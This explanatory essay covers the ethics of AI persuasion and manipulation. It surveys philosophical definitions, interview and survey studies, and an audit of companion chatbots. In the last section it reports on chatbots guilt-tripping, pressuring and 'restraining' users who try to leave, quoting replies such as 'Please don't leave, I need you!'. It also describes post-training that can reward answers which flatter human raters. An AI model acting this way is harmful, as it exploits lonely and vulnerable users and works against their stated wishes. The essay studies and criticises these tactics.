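# Persuasion and manipulation by AI systems: the ethical concerns and where stakeholders disagree

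## What counts as persuasion, manipulation and deception, and who has a stake

Persuasive technology is technology designed to change what people think or do without forcing them. Examples include a step counter that congratulates its owner and a shopping site that counts down the minutes left on an offer. Artificial intelligence has expanded the category to include recommender systems that pick the next video and chatbots that give advice, carry advertisements, argue about politics and play the part of a friend. Critics worry that these systems weaken people's control over their own decisions, deceive them and, through their design, steer them against their own interests. They also worry that the young, the lonely and the ill bear most of the harm.

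People disagree about which kinds of influence are wrong, though hardly anyone objects to all influence. Most people would approve of a doctor talking a patient into giving up cigarettes, for example. How wrongful influence is defined affects what companies would have to change in their products. If the wrong is hiding the influence, a company can partly fix it with a notice, but if the wrong is influencing users without regard for whether they have good reasons for what they do, the company may have to change the goal its system is designed to achieve.

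### Origins

The behaviour scientist B. J. Fogg started the study of persuasive technology at Stanford University in 1996 and named it captology, from "computers as persuasive technologies". *Autonomy and the social dilemma of online manipulative behavior* (Botes, 2022) quotes his definition of a persuasive technology as a computer product "intentionally designed to change a person's attitudes or behavior in a predetermined way". "Intentionally" excludes side effects. Cars and motorways helped create the American suburbs, for example, but nobody built them to persuade people to commute. "Predetermined" means that somebody chose the outcome beforehand. Both words describe a step counter better than a system that learns for itself what persuades people.

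In 1999 Daniel Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander proposed the first ethical principles for persuasive technology. They judged persuasion by the persuader's motives, methods and outcome, and held that a computer could not be blamed for any of these because it could not form intentions. In their view, if someone loses all their savings to a slot machine with a gripping storyline, the people who made and bought the machine are responsible, along with the gambler.

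Under the eight principles, designers should not use a machine to persuade people if the outcome or the motive would be wrong had a person done the persuading. They should take responsibility for every outcome they could reasonably have predicted. They should respect users' privacy as much as their own, and take particular care when a product passes personal information to someone else. They should not misinform people, even to help them. For example, a bathroom scale that understates a teenager's weight to prevent an eating disorder breaks this rule. They should never try to persuade anyone of something they would not consent to be persuaded of themselves.

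Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander called this last one the golden principle. It is easy to apply but too easy to satisfy, because a rich designer who likes games may gladly accept a prompt to keep playing that would ruin somebody else. They backed the principle with John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which means choosing rules without knowing which position in society one will occupy. This helps because the designer has to imagine being the person who loses the money, but it also means that the designer's own consent no longer settles whether the prompt is acceptable.

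Under the remaining principle, designers should disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes, except where doing so would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal. This exception leaves a larger gap. Much of the philosophical debate since then has been about whether good goals can excuse influence that works only while nobody notices it.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the best-known account of manipulation in digital ethics. It starts with three related concepts: persuasion, coercion and deception. Persuading people means offering them reasons they can think about and evaluate. Coercing them means restricting their options until only one is rational. Persuasion is almost always acceptable and coercion almost never is, but both are done openly. Deceiving people means giving them a false belief,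 either by lying or by saying something true while leaving out the crucial fact.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional and covert influence over people's decisions that targets and exploits weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if people are unaware of it and could not easily discover it by asking themselves what was affecting their choice. The weaknesses may be common to nearly everyone, such as the tendency to follow what other people do, or personal, such as a fear, a debt or a bad week. Under this definition, deception is only one form of manipulation, since a manipulator can also influence desires and emotions, or frame true information so that it misleads.

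One of their examples is an advertisement with a psychiatrist's contact details. It is not manipulative when it simply appears on a health website, but it becomes manipulative if a system shows it only to people it identifies as likely to be depressed, and only at the times of day when they feel worst.

The harm, on this account, is to autonomy, a person's ability to decide and act on reasons they would accept as their own. Philosophers often say this requires both the competence to think a choice through and act on it, and values that the person would endorse on reflection. Susser and colleagues require only that people be able to reflect, not that they do so for every purchase. Covert influence can lead people towards ends they never chose, or move them by reasons that are not theirs. On Susser and colleagues' view, the second harm is always present, even when the manipulator means well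 and the target ends up healthier or richer, though saving a life might outweigh it.

*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a 2019 reply by the philosopher Michael Klenk and the communication researcher Jeff Hancock, disputes the step from manipulation to lost autonomy. It argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims a loss of autonomy has to show it with evidence. Botes accepts that some manipulation may leave autonomy intact but maintains that the link to lost autonomy is clear with hidden techniques, which push people against their own values. Klenk and Hancock have the stronger argument if the claim is about how much damage a given product does, because a definition cannot establish that.

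On the hidden-influence account, AI is worrying because it finds people's weaknesses easily and exploits them without their noticing. Data brokers and platforms compile thousands of data points about a person, interfaces are adjusted in response, and users stop noticing an app once they are used to it. The remedies on this account are to collect less data and make people more aware. Susser and colleagues doubt that a bare notice would be enough, because people would also need to know who is steering them, how and why.

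But some manipulation seems to happen openly. In a case by the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels guilty and cancels the trip. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* gives a digital example. An expert in online marketing who is approaching thirty and has no plans for children starts to see advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why they have appeared and tries to ignore them, but she still begins to doubt her decision.

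Susser and colleagues reply that people who tempt or guilt others openly are usually trying to do it covertly and failing. Once the target notices the attempt, it becomes one more consideration to weigh. This reply fits a clumsy salesman better than the father, because the father hides nothing and doesn't need to.

Klenk's second objection does not depend on intuitions about cases. If manipulation has to stay hidden, then a trick stops being manipulation when its victim sees through it. Victims who could have seen through it also begin to look partly at fault, and governments get an excuse to educate the public when they should be regulating the perpetrators. The objection is a good one against the strict definition but weaker against Susser and colleagues' full account. They treat attempted covertness as central and keep the strict sense for manipulation that succeeds, so a regulator could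 still act against attempts.

### Careless influence

Klenk defines manipulation by what the influencer cares about rather than what the target notices. An influencer aims to manipulate a target if and only if it aims to get the target to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether that method reveals to the target whatever reasons there may be to do so. Roughly, the manipulator would have used the method even if it had shown the target no reason at all. The father who tries to make his daughter feel guilty meets both conditions, whether or not she notices what he is doing.

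Klenk first called such influence "careless", but in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) he prefers "indifferent", because "careless" suggested laziness and manipulators often take great care. He also borrows an awkward case from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician gives voters sound arguments only because she has worked out that they will win. She says nothing false and appeals to reason throughout. On the indifference view she still manipulates voters, because she would have dropped the arguments if something else had polled better.

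The later version doesn't require human intention. A means of influence can have a function, such as a "watch next" button's function of keeping people watching. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) asks whether that function includes showing people reasons. For a recommender system that optimises for attention, it doesn't. The system may recommend a useful video, but it selects videos for how well they hold attention, not for their usefulness.

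Klenk's definition counts much ordinary influence as manipulation, since sellers rarely aim to reveal buyers' reasons to them, and parents often just want their children to put their shoes on. Klenk accepts this consequence. He answers that manipulation, as he defines it, is not wrong by definition; much of it is permissible, and we need a separate moral theory to determine which. His position is consistent, but people who call an app manipulative generally mean to accuse its makers of wrongdoing, and on his view the label leaves open whether they did anything wrong.

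The problem is more serious with generative AI. Klenk concedes that all such systems might turn out to be manipulative on his account, which wouldn't help anyone tell the good ones from the bad. As a start, he suggests comparing a system's actual output with what it would have produced for the same user if its aim had been to reveal reasons. Nobody has yet explained in detail how to construct that ideal answer. Until somebody does, the account is more useful for asking a company about its goals than for checking a transcript.

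Two older accounts are also in use. One defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Klenk objects that trusting a credible witness also bypasses deliberation but involves no manipulation, while peer pressure can manipulate people who are thinking clearly. The other, which the philosopher Robert Noggle developed, defines manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator intends to make someone believe, want or feel something they should not. This definition fits fraud but poorly fits the case of a web designer who runs an automated test of several page layouts and lets the software install whichever sells most. That layout may trap customers even though nobody intended to trick them. Most of these accounts treat manipulation as influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning. The indifference account does not require this, since it can count a sound argument as manipulation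 if the speaker chose it only because it works. The accounts also differ on whether the influence has to be hidden and whether anyone has to intend it.

### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

On several of these accounts, a program without intentions cannot manipulate anyone. Noggle's trickster intends the target to make a mistake, and Susser and colleagues include intention in their definition. A chatbot's maker could then argue that no manipulation occurred, because the company meant no harm and the program has no intentions.

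If manipulation doesn't require intention, it is hard to explain why some influences that bypass reasoning aren't manipulative. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a short essay by the philosopher Jessica Pepp and her co-authors, gives the example of a man named Daniel. Another person sets off in him a sudden desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a former relationship. The influence acts directly on Daniel's desires and bypasses his reasoning, but the other person has not manipulated him. Pepp and her co-authors see two possible responses. One, which they think will work, is to revise the intention-free account so that it covers algorithms but not Daniel's case. The other is to admit that people don't really know what they mean when they call a machine manipulative.

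Function seems the best candidate for the revision. The effect on Daniel was an accident, and nothing about the other person existed because it had that effect. An engagement algorithm, by contrast, promotes a post because similar posts have held people's attention before. Klenk distinguishes accidental influence from influence that a function explains, and describes the view of Pepp and her co-authors as related to his own. The objection from intent then becomes only a question about blame. A machine may manipulate without anyone having planned it, and the people who chose its goal, saw the results and left it running can still be held responsible.

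Lawmakers have mostly avoided the philosophical debate, as their rules on dark patterns show. Design researchers use the term for interface choices that exploit weaknesses in people's decision-making and push them to act against their own interests, or at least in the site's. Standard examples are a free trial that becomes a paid subscription by default and a subscription that is much harder to cancel than to start. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, has drawn up a taxonomy for chatbots. The legal meaning is narrower. The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 covers only the interfaces of online platforms, and only practices that materially distort or impair people's ability to make free and informed choices, "either on purpose or in effect". California's privacy law applies to interfaces with the "substantial effect" of subverting or impairing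 a user's autonomy or choice. Both laws therefore set a threshold of seriousness that the researchers do not. Neither requires proof of intent, though the EU's rules on manipulative AI add further tests.

Theorists disagree about how to classify dark patterns. Susser and colleagues argue that a dark pattern that openly inconveniences people isn't manipulation, because it hides nothing. Klenk considers a hard-to-cancel subscription a clear case of manipulation. Botes calls it coercion when pop-up advertisements are so relentless that a visitor gives in just to get rid of them.

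### One message from a savings chatbot

Suppose a bank puts a chatbot into its savings app, and one evening it tells a customer, "People like you saved more this month."

Suppose first that the message is true, and customers with similar incomes and rents did save more. Then nobody has deceived her. On the hidden-influence account, whether the message is manipulative depends on whether she can see how it influences her. If she understands that the bank is using a comparison to encourage her, she can weigh it like any other encouragement. If the comparison works by triggering an urge to conform that she doesn't notice, and the bank chose it for that reason, the message is plausibly manipulative even though every word is accurate. On the trickery account, it probably isn't manipulative, since nobody intends her to make a mistake.

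On the indifference account, the bank's reason for choosing the message matters far more than its wording. If a designer chose it because the savings of similar households seemed good evidence of what this customer could afford, the message reveals a reason and counts as persuasion. But if the bank tested forty messages and chose this one because it brought in the most deposits, the bank is like Gorin's politician, who tells the truth because it happens to work best.

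If the sentence is false, because similar customers saved less or because "people like you" means people who earn twice as much, it is deception. It breaks Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's rule against misinforming people, however good saving may be for her. Susser and colleagues would also count it as manipulation, provided that somebody at the bank intended it. But a language model can invent a statistic without anyone intending it. She ends up with the same false belief and may move the same money, yet anyone who defines deception narrowly, as intentionally causing a false belief, has to call this an error. Klenk compares generative AI with what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech that is indifferent to whether it is true. On Klenk's account, indifference is enough for manipulation.

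In the last version the sentence is true again, but the app has detected from her late-night balance checks that she is anxious about money, and it sends the message then. This is like the psychiatrist's advertisement, and for Susser and colleagues it is a very clear case of manipulation because it is covert, targets one person and exploits a weakness. Her larger balance at the end of the month would not cancel the harm, though it might help to justify it. On the indifference account, the app manipulated her if it chose the moment because anxious people deposit more, but not if she had just asked whether she could afford to save and the figure helped to answer her.

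The two theories differ on whether it would help for the app to add, "You are seeing this now because you seem worried about money." The notice would disclose much of what was hidden, which would remove much of the first objection. The second objection would remain, because the bank still chose the moment for its effect on deposits. The golden principle gives no firm answer here, because some designers would welcome such a message at midnight and others would delete the app.

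### What chatbots change

Advertisers exploited anxiety long before computers, but three features of current AI make the problem harder. The first is conversation. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that these systems invite people to experience their output as if a person had produced it, roughly as a chair invites sitting. Coherent, responsive talk is enough to bring out the habits people use with one another, even if they don't believe the chatbot understands them, and a voice or an apparent memory strengthens the effect. People who have learned to distrust banner advertisements may not be wary of a chatbot that seems to listen patiently.

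Conversation also changes how systems get personal data. Earlier systems had to infer people's weaknesses from clicks and purchases. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents describing how the company could tell when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". According to Susser and colleagues, Facebook said it had never used this ability to target advertisements, but did not deny that it could. A chatbot may not need to infer weaknesses, because its users volunteer the information. Klenk notes that people may disclose more to a system that seems sympathetic and does not judge them, which can benefit someone with a stigmatized problem. The same disclosure also reveals that person's weaknesses to the operator.

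The last change is in how companies train the systems. After a language model has learned from a large body of text, its makers adjust its behaviour in a stage called post-training. In the common procedure that Klenk describes, people write sample answers for the model to imitate, and people then rank answers the model produces. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the rankings record which answer people preferred but not why, training reinforces an answer that won by flattering the rater as much as one that won by giving the rater a good reason.

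Raters could in principle mark down manipulative answers, but Klenk doubts that they would catch them, since people have a questionable record of spotting manipulation and their judgements about it can differ strikingly from philosophers' definitions. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that systems can learn manipulative behaviour in several settings without their designers intending it, for example because developers often train them to imitate human data. These are ways manipulation could arise, and experiments are needed to find out how much of it does. By a long-standing rule, designers are responsible for outcomes they could reasonably have predicted, so a company that has read such warnings can no longer claim that the outcome was a surprise.

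### The stakeholders

A stakeholder is any group that makes, sells, uses, studies, regulates or is affected by a system. Products like the savings chatbot have at least eight.

| Group | What it wants from a product |
|---|---|
| Users | Help, entertainment or company, on terms they can understand, and an easy way to stop |
| Families and others close to users | Assurance that the product will not harm someone they care about, and somebody to hold responsible if it does |
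| Designers and engineers | Something people like and come back to, and a measure of success that they can act on |
| AI companies and their investors | Revenue, growth and engagement (how much and how long people use the product, as its maker measures it), without scandals or lawsuits |
| Advertisers and businesses that deploy the system | Sales, and customers who trust the system enough to buy |
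| Researchers | Access to models and usage data, and effects that they can measure |
| Campaigners | Protection for children and other vulnerable people, through duties that somebody enforces |
| Lawmakers and regulators | Rules that are clear enough to apply and that leave useful products on the market |

These wishes conflict most often over engagement. A company takes long sessions as evidence that people value the product, a designer's promotion may depend on them, and they may be a parent's whole complaint. Members of the same group also disagree. Klenk observes that some people may willingly adopt a health assistant that uses effective but manipulative tactics. Similarly, one bank customer might want the savings app to play on her worries because nothing else has ever made her save, while another would be appalled.

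Klenk wants designers to ask these groups what they count as manipulation. He reports that this research is at an early stage, but already shows that people judge the seriousness of manipulation differently in different contexts. He also sees a limit to relying on their answers, because a persuasive enough system could change its users' views about what manipulation is until they judged covert influence to be legitimate persuasion. Their approval would then be no reason to revise the definition.

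## What designers, companies, officials, researchers and users say when asked

Several research teams have asked people who design, sell, regulate, study or use software about persuasion and manipulation. Most of these studies are small, and most concern websites and apps rather than chatbots. In the two most detailed studies, participants could generally describe respectful design, but they tended to think that someone else decides whether it happens.

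### Twenty-two designers and a newsletter

The most useful evidence comes from watching designers work before asking for their opinions. For *Ethical Tensions in UX Design Practice*, Sánchez Chamorro, Bongard-Blanchy and Koenig (2023) recruited 22 professionals in user experience (UX) design, who plan how a website or app looks and behaves. The designers worked in eight groups, four for an imaginary human-rights charity and four for an imaginary fast-fashion shop. All eight had to get visitors to the client's website to give their email addresses for a newsletter. Each designer sketched eight ideas in eight minutes, developed a favourite and pitched it. The groups then produced joint designs and spent half an hour discussing how these would influence people.

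The designers treated influence as a trade in which visitors gave an address and got something back. They began with reasons, such as the good the charity does or what the shop sells, and then added rewards. Some were material, like stickers, discounts or a styling service, and others were feelings, like hope or belonging. One designer explained that people who put the charity's sticker on their car would feel they were good people and would also advertise the charity for free. Another chose sad but hopeful photographs, including one of a girl among ruins, reasoning that visitors need inspiration as well as grim facts.

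Nearly everyone was wary of interrupting visitors and preferred "sticky" elements, which stay on the screen as people browse, to "friction", which stops people mid-task. One designer described a pop-up that appears once, a fixed banner for anyone who ignores the pop-up, and a reminder at the checkout. Several also wanted to run A/B tests, which show different visitors different versions of a page to find which works best, much as the savings bank did with its forty messages.

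The designers appealed to autonomy, trust, transparency and ease of use when they judged their own designs. Autonomy mostly meant that visitors could close the window. One designer on the shop brief said that visitors were free to withhold their address, though they would then miss a 20 per cent discount. Transparency meant showing contact details and a privacy policy so that visitors would trust the client enough to sign up. Sánchez Chamorro and colleagues point out that transparency then becomes a way to collect addresses. The designers also left it unclear whether they meant transparency about the client's aims or about how the page influenced people.

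The designers' verdicts depended heavily on the client. Only one group, working for the charity, asked whether it was manipulating anyone. A head of design said that an enormous "subscribe" button would not be a dark pattern if the organisation was trying to save the planet. Designers on the charity brief saw nothing manipulative in true stories about war or hunger, while those on the shop brief admitted that similar storytelling could be manipulative. The distinction is partly reasonable, since a charity's work is a real reason to subscribe to its newsletter. But on Klenk's indifference account, a charity that keeps a story only because it collected the most addresses in a test is manipulating its readers, just as a shop doing the same would be.

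The designers found it hard to imagine side effects. When the moderator asked about the impact of their work, they mostly named their goal of gaining more subscribers. With further prompting, they identified people who might be easier to influence, including the lonely, the young and those with little money.

### How visible and how forceful

Sánchez Chamorro and colleagues sorted these designs using a scheme adapted from one by the design researcher Nynke Tromp and her co-authors. It classifies an influence by how apparent it is to the user and how free the user is to do something else.

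| | Weak force: easy to do otherwise | Strong force: hard to do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| **Apparent to the user** | Persuasion | Coercion |
| **Hidden from the user** | Manipulation | Manipulation |

Few of the sketches forced anyone to do anything, so the problem was that the influence was hard to notice. Because the designers wanted to avoid annoying people, they replaced blunt requests with subtler ones, which the researchers say can turn persuasion into manipulation. A pop-up is irritating, but its purpose is obvious, and it may even help people decide if it gives them information they need at the right moment. A warm photograph chosen to lower a visitor's guard is much more pleasant but much harder to recognize as an influence.

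This is the study's most interesting claim, but no visitors saw the sketches, so it is unknown whether they would have missed the influence or found a discount hard to resist. The scheme also needs to specify what has to be visible. Visitors can always see a banner that follows them down the page, but they may overlook the effect of seeing it so often. Like the hidden-influence account, the scheme doesn't cover open manipulation, such as the father guilt-tripping his daughter.

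The scheme is more convincing as a checklist. Sánchez Chamorro and colleagues turn it into questions that designers can ask about their own work. Does the design give users what they want today but work against what they want in the long run? Would some groups find the incentive or the emotional appeal especially hard to resist? Does the page emphasise one choice against the user's interests?

### Commercial pressure, as designers describe it

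The designers all agreed that the client is responsible for the design choices. They relied on legal departments to tell them where the limits were, and they knew that European data protection law applied to their work but not always what it required. They saw two ways to avoid building something manipulative: choosing their employer carefully, or refusing the job and accepting the consequences. One had chosen their current employer over a company like Amazon. A freelancer thought refusing was the right advice but hard to follow when "you need to eat".

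Some preferred to educate the client. One suggested explaining that twenty addresses from interested people may be worth more than a hundred from uninterested people. This is a business argument, and it works only when the shorter list is in fact worth more.

The designers chose fixed banners, emotional rewards and A/B tests even though the client in the exercise was fictional and nobody's salary depended on the number of subscribers. Commercial pressure therefore cannot fully explain their sketches, though it probably explains a lot about their jobs. The brief asked for an "effective" solution, and habit may explain the rest. Designers with more freedom wouldn't necessarily agree with each other. When Price (2018) interviewed six UX designers, they variously judged persuasive technologies by duties, by consequences and by what was practical.

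### Nine interviews about who is responsible

Jakab and Cevro (2024) asked a wider range of people about responsibility for *Towards Ethical AI in Persuasive Technology*, their master's thesis at Aalborg University in Denmark. They interviewed only nine people: two from companies, one developer, two government officials and four researchers. They deliberately left out users, and found seven of the nine through their own contacts or people those contacts suggested. The interviews are useful for the arguments they contain, but they don't show how common any view is.

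The interviewees gave companies a large share of the responsibility. One official argued that people who build and profit from a service should bear more responsibility than civil society. A company representative agreed that firms must answer for what they make. The developer, who runs a nutrition app, said that the company or developer should take the blame if an app steers people against their own interests, and that the state should also protect those people. Interviewees expected governments to write and enforce rules, and researchers to consider whether a project needs AI at all. They also said that users, who were not interviewed, should learn how AI works, doubt its output and join the debate about regulation.

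Yet Jakab and Cevro found people in every group passing responsibility on, which they call "absolvement":

- The developer said he was less responsible than whoever had built the AI model inside his app. He also treated his terms and conditions as a safety net, so that in the worst case the company would not have to take the blame.
- A company representative said that customers must answer for how they use the product.
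- One official expected most national politicians to say that someone should control AI, and to do little else.
- A researcher left the deeper ethical questions to "the ethics guys".

Another researcher described how people can use AI as an excuse for their decisions. An official deciding a custody case might follow a system's recommendation despite disagreeing with it, because following it is safer for the official. Because several parties could be held responsible, a complaint about a manipulative app could go from the app's maker to the model's maker and back to the user without anyone accepting it.

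The case for holding users responsible is the least convincing. One official asked at what point people become accountable for themselves, which is a fair question about someone who ignores a clear warning. But two of the researchers said that people often don't realise they are being influenced, and that they share too much when they have complete control over their data. Noticing the influence may not protect them either. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on software that warns people about manipulation in AI conversations, cites research in which users who identified a manipulative design still reported that it had influenced them.

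Companies and officials did not simply take opposite sides on regulation. One company representative firmly favoured laws. The developer thought that America moved faster because it regulated less, but he did not believe that businesses could regulate themselves. One researcher called regulation a blunt tool. Another warned against stifling innovation but also reported complaints that the EU's AI Act was too weak. An official worried about the speed of lawmaking, since a solid European law takes two years to write and two more to take effect, while the technology changes every week.

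Some of the strongest statements against regulation were also second-hand. One researcher said that most of industry sees regulation as a barrier. Another described a strong consensus among researchers that regulation blocks AI development, and attributed this to a culture long used to easy access to data. These accounts may be accurate, but they are not a substitute for interviewing the people they describe.

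The interviewees were more consistent about motives, mostly naming outside pressures such as the law, reputation, customers and money. The developer admitted that his start-up had little time to explain to users what they should expect, because it was concentrating on features. One researcher recalled a former Yahoo employee saying that bosses there answered ethical concerns with "as long as it's legal". If that attitude is common, changing the law would affect products more than changing designers' opinions would.

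### Software's makers and its users

*Perceptions of Ethics in Persuasive User Interfaces* (Branch, Beaton and colleagues, 2021), a study from the Rochester Institute of Technology, included users' views. The researchers surveyed students and staff at one American institution and interviewed 12 software professionals. The study grew out of Branch's 2019 thesis, *Perceptions of the Ethics of Persuasive Technology*, and predates ChatGPT.

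The survey drew 438 responses and asked people to choose a snack from one of four mock-up screens. One screen showed four fruits and vegetables with photographs at the top and listed other snacks, including chocolate and crisps, in plain text below. Another used photographs for less healthy snacks instead. A third offered only healthy snacks and featured two of them, and a control screen listed everything alphabetically with equal prominence.

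On the screen that promoted healthy snacks, 53 of 74 people chose a featured item, compared with about 30 expected from random choice. On the screen that promoted less healthy ones, 43 of 83 did, compared with about 33 expected. Branch and colleagues conclude that the persuasion worked, but random choice is a poor comparison because people like some snacks more than others. Choices were far from evenly spread even on the control screen, where nothing was featured. The study is better evidence of what people think about persuasion than of how well it works.

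After choosing, participants learned why the designer had supposedly arranged the screen that way. When the purpose was to encourage healthy snacking, 44 people reacted positively and 19 negatively. When it was to sell snacks for manufacturers, 10 reacted positively and 58 negatively. Many others were neutral in both cases. About half of those who saw a persuasive screen said they had felt persuaded, compared with about a fifth of those who saw the control. Branch and colleagues call the result for the persuasive screens inconclusive because it was close to an even split, but the difference from the control suggests many people noticed something.

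Nine of the 12 professionals were willing to work on persuasive software under at least some conditions. Some had in mind guiding people through a program, while others had in mind marketing, which one described as part of the culture. One who refused pointed to loot boxes, the paid random rewards in video games, and said it was unethical to target people in moments of poor impulse control.

They were stricter about deception. Eight of the 12 rejected working on deceptive software, including two who had done it before and preferred not to do it again. One of those who would consider it would do so only in extreme circumstances, such as needing health insurance for a seriously ill spouse.

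Consumers were reacting to a particular attempt to influence them, while the professionals, all contacts of the first author, were judging a general kind of work. Their apparent disagreement about selling may therefore not be real, since the same person could approve of marketing at the office and resent it when buying a snack.

### What the public says about chatbots

Opinion polls reach far more people, but their questions are less precise. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026, about half of whom used chatbots. None of the published questions was about whether chatbots manipulate people. The closest were about trust. 59% of respondents had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or none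 in the government to regulate it effectively. Much of the public therefore distrusts the two institutions that the Aalborg interviewees most wanted to put in charge.

Chatbot users were fairly relaxed about their own lives, but people were more pessimistic about others. In the detailed results, Gottfried and colleagues report that 74% of users thought chatbots neither helped nor hurt their happiness, while 16% thought they helped and 9% thought they hurt. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults about people who turn to chatbots for support. *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that 39% said chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, and 19% said the opposite. These results do not contradict each other, because the second survey included people who never use chatbots and asked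 about a more vulnerable group. Neither survey can measure manipulation, because people cannot report influence they did not notice.

In a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, 61% of over 2,000 registered voters called it unacceptable for companies to offer chatbots designed to form romantic or erotic relationships with users, according to Chris MacKenzie, who announced the results. This result is about a type of product and doesn't show which tactics people would object to in a chatbot they otherwise accepted.

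### From stated views to products

Some researchers hope to change products by appealing to companies' own interests. In April 2026, Essmeyer, Gunawan and colleagues brought together researchers, legal experts and practitioners for a workshop at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction (*Bridge Over Troubled Water*, 2026). They wanted to move beyond a "purely adversarial framing" and develop designs that serve both users and firms. They argue that deceptive designs hurt businesses by frustrating customers, lowering satisfaction and damaging trust in the brand. The 14 accepted papers covered topics from digital finance to generative AI, and one was about whether AI tools that write interfaces will make dark patterns more common.

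In the workshop's own proposal, Essmeyer and colleagues cite a study that reveals a weak point in the business argument. The study found a mismatch between how satisfied people said they were with social media and how they used it. If dissatisfied people keep using a service, it can keep earning money from them. The business argument should be strongest where customers can easily leave, but some dark patterns are designed to make leaving difficult.

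Interviews with people who build chatbots would test more directly whether good intentions affect products, but few exist. The closest substitute is *Minimum Viable Ethics*, for which Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at technology companies. Many had set up review procedures, documentation and technical tools, but had much less effect on the products themselves. They had no authority over product teams, depended on support from senior leaders and struggled to make a case about harms that had not happened yet. Their goals also conflicted with the product teams' features and deadlines.

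They did best when they presented an ethical problem as a legal risk or a product defect. Ahlawat and colleagues conclude that this leaves little room for concerns that are neither. Manipulation can easily be one of them, since a chatbot that keeps people talking may break no law and work exactly as its makers intended. The interviews covered AI ethics in general, and product managers might describe events differently. Still, these accounts come from inside companies, and they suggest that we can infer little about what a company will release from the fact that it has an ethics team.

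*AI Watchdog* cites a benchmark, DarkBench, that found dark patterns in about half of conversations across 14 AI models. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found tactics in companion apps that kept people on the app after they had meant to leave, and *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes designs that exploit people's impulse to look after a relationship. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) calls on designers and AI companies to eliminate harmful dark patterns instead of treating them as normal. Most of the 22 designers would probably agree, but they say the decision is up to the client.

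## Companion chatbots that discourage users from leaving

A companion chatbot is designed to act as a friend, partner or character with whom the user has a relationship. Much of what people want from one, such as attention, affection and memory of past conversations, also keeps them talking, so it is hard to tell whether a reply serves the user or the company. Replies to goodbyes are easier to judge, because someone who types "I think I'll log off now" has said they want to leave, and a reply that tries to stop them works against that wish.

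*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* is a working paper on how companion chatbots respond when users try to leave. Julian De Freitas, a Harvard Business School researcher, wrote it with Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp. It combines an audit of six apps with three experiments. Campaigners and journalists have cited it often, though not always accurately.

### Why a goodbye is worth money

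About 11% to 20% of users said goodbye to their chatbot before leaving, depending on the data set, according to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). After long conversations on some apps, more than half did. De Freitas told the Gazette that a goodbye is a voluntary signal that the user is about to leave, and that a company that earns money from engagement is tempted to exploit it.

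Users often tell a companion app that they are leaving, especially those who have been talking longest, whereas an online shop has to guess when a visitor is losing interest. The app can also take advantage of users' good manners, because most people find it awkward to walk away from a question or a plea. De Freitas points out that friends may say goodbye ten times before anyone leaves.

Companion apps have a particular reason to discourage users from ending a conversation. Their sessions can be as long as those on gaming platforms, but they lose many of their customers over time. A product manager worried about those losses may welcome anything that lengthens a session, even if it makes the customer less likely to come back next month.

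### Twelve hundred goodbyes

The audit covered 200 replies from each of six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. Each time, the researchers opened a new account or conversation, let the chatbot answer four messages, and then sent a goodbye chosen at random from a prepared list. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, they talked to randomly selected popular characters. The paper calls these "real farewells", although the researchers supplied the goodbyes and only the chatbots' replies were real.

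Two of the authors read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six categories. They agreed almost perfectly, and the analysis used only the replies they agreed on.

| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts it | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
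| Emotional pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Offers something for staying | "I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 16% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | Writes as if the user needs its permission to go | Grabs the user's arm and says, "No, you're not going" | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | Another remark about the earlier topic | 3% |

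The shares add up to slightly more than 100%, so some replies must have used more than one tactic.

PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, which is designed for mental health and wellbeing, used none. A single app is weak evidence that an app's purpose determines how it responds to a goodbye, but it does show that a companion app can respond without these tactics.

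The paper's headline figure of 37% covers only the five apps other than Flourish, where 374 of 1,000 replies were manipulative. Across all six apps, the share is 374 of 1,200, or 31%. The abstract obscures this by giving the 37% alongside the full 1,200 replies.

Some press reports, including NDTV's *Harvard Study Finds Popular AI Chatbots Use Emotional Manipulation*, give 43% as the share of the same 1,200 messages that were manipulative. That figure is wrong for the six apps together, and 37% is correct only for the five that used the tactics. The counts for each app produce 43% only if both Chai and Flourish are excluded, which may explain the error. The figure could also come from an earlier draft, because the paper's closing discussion still describes "nearly half" of the replies as manipulative.

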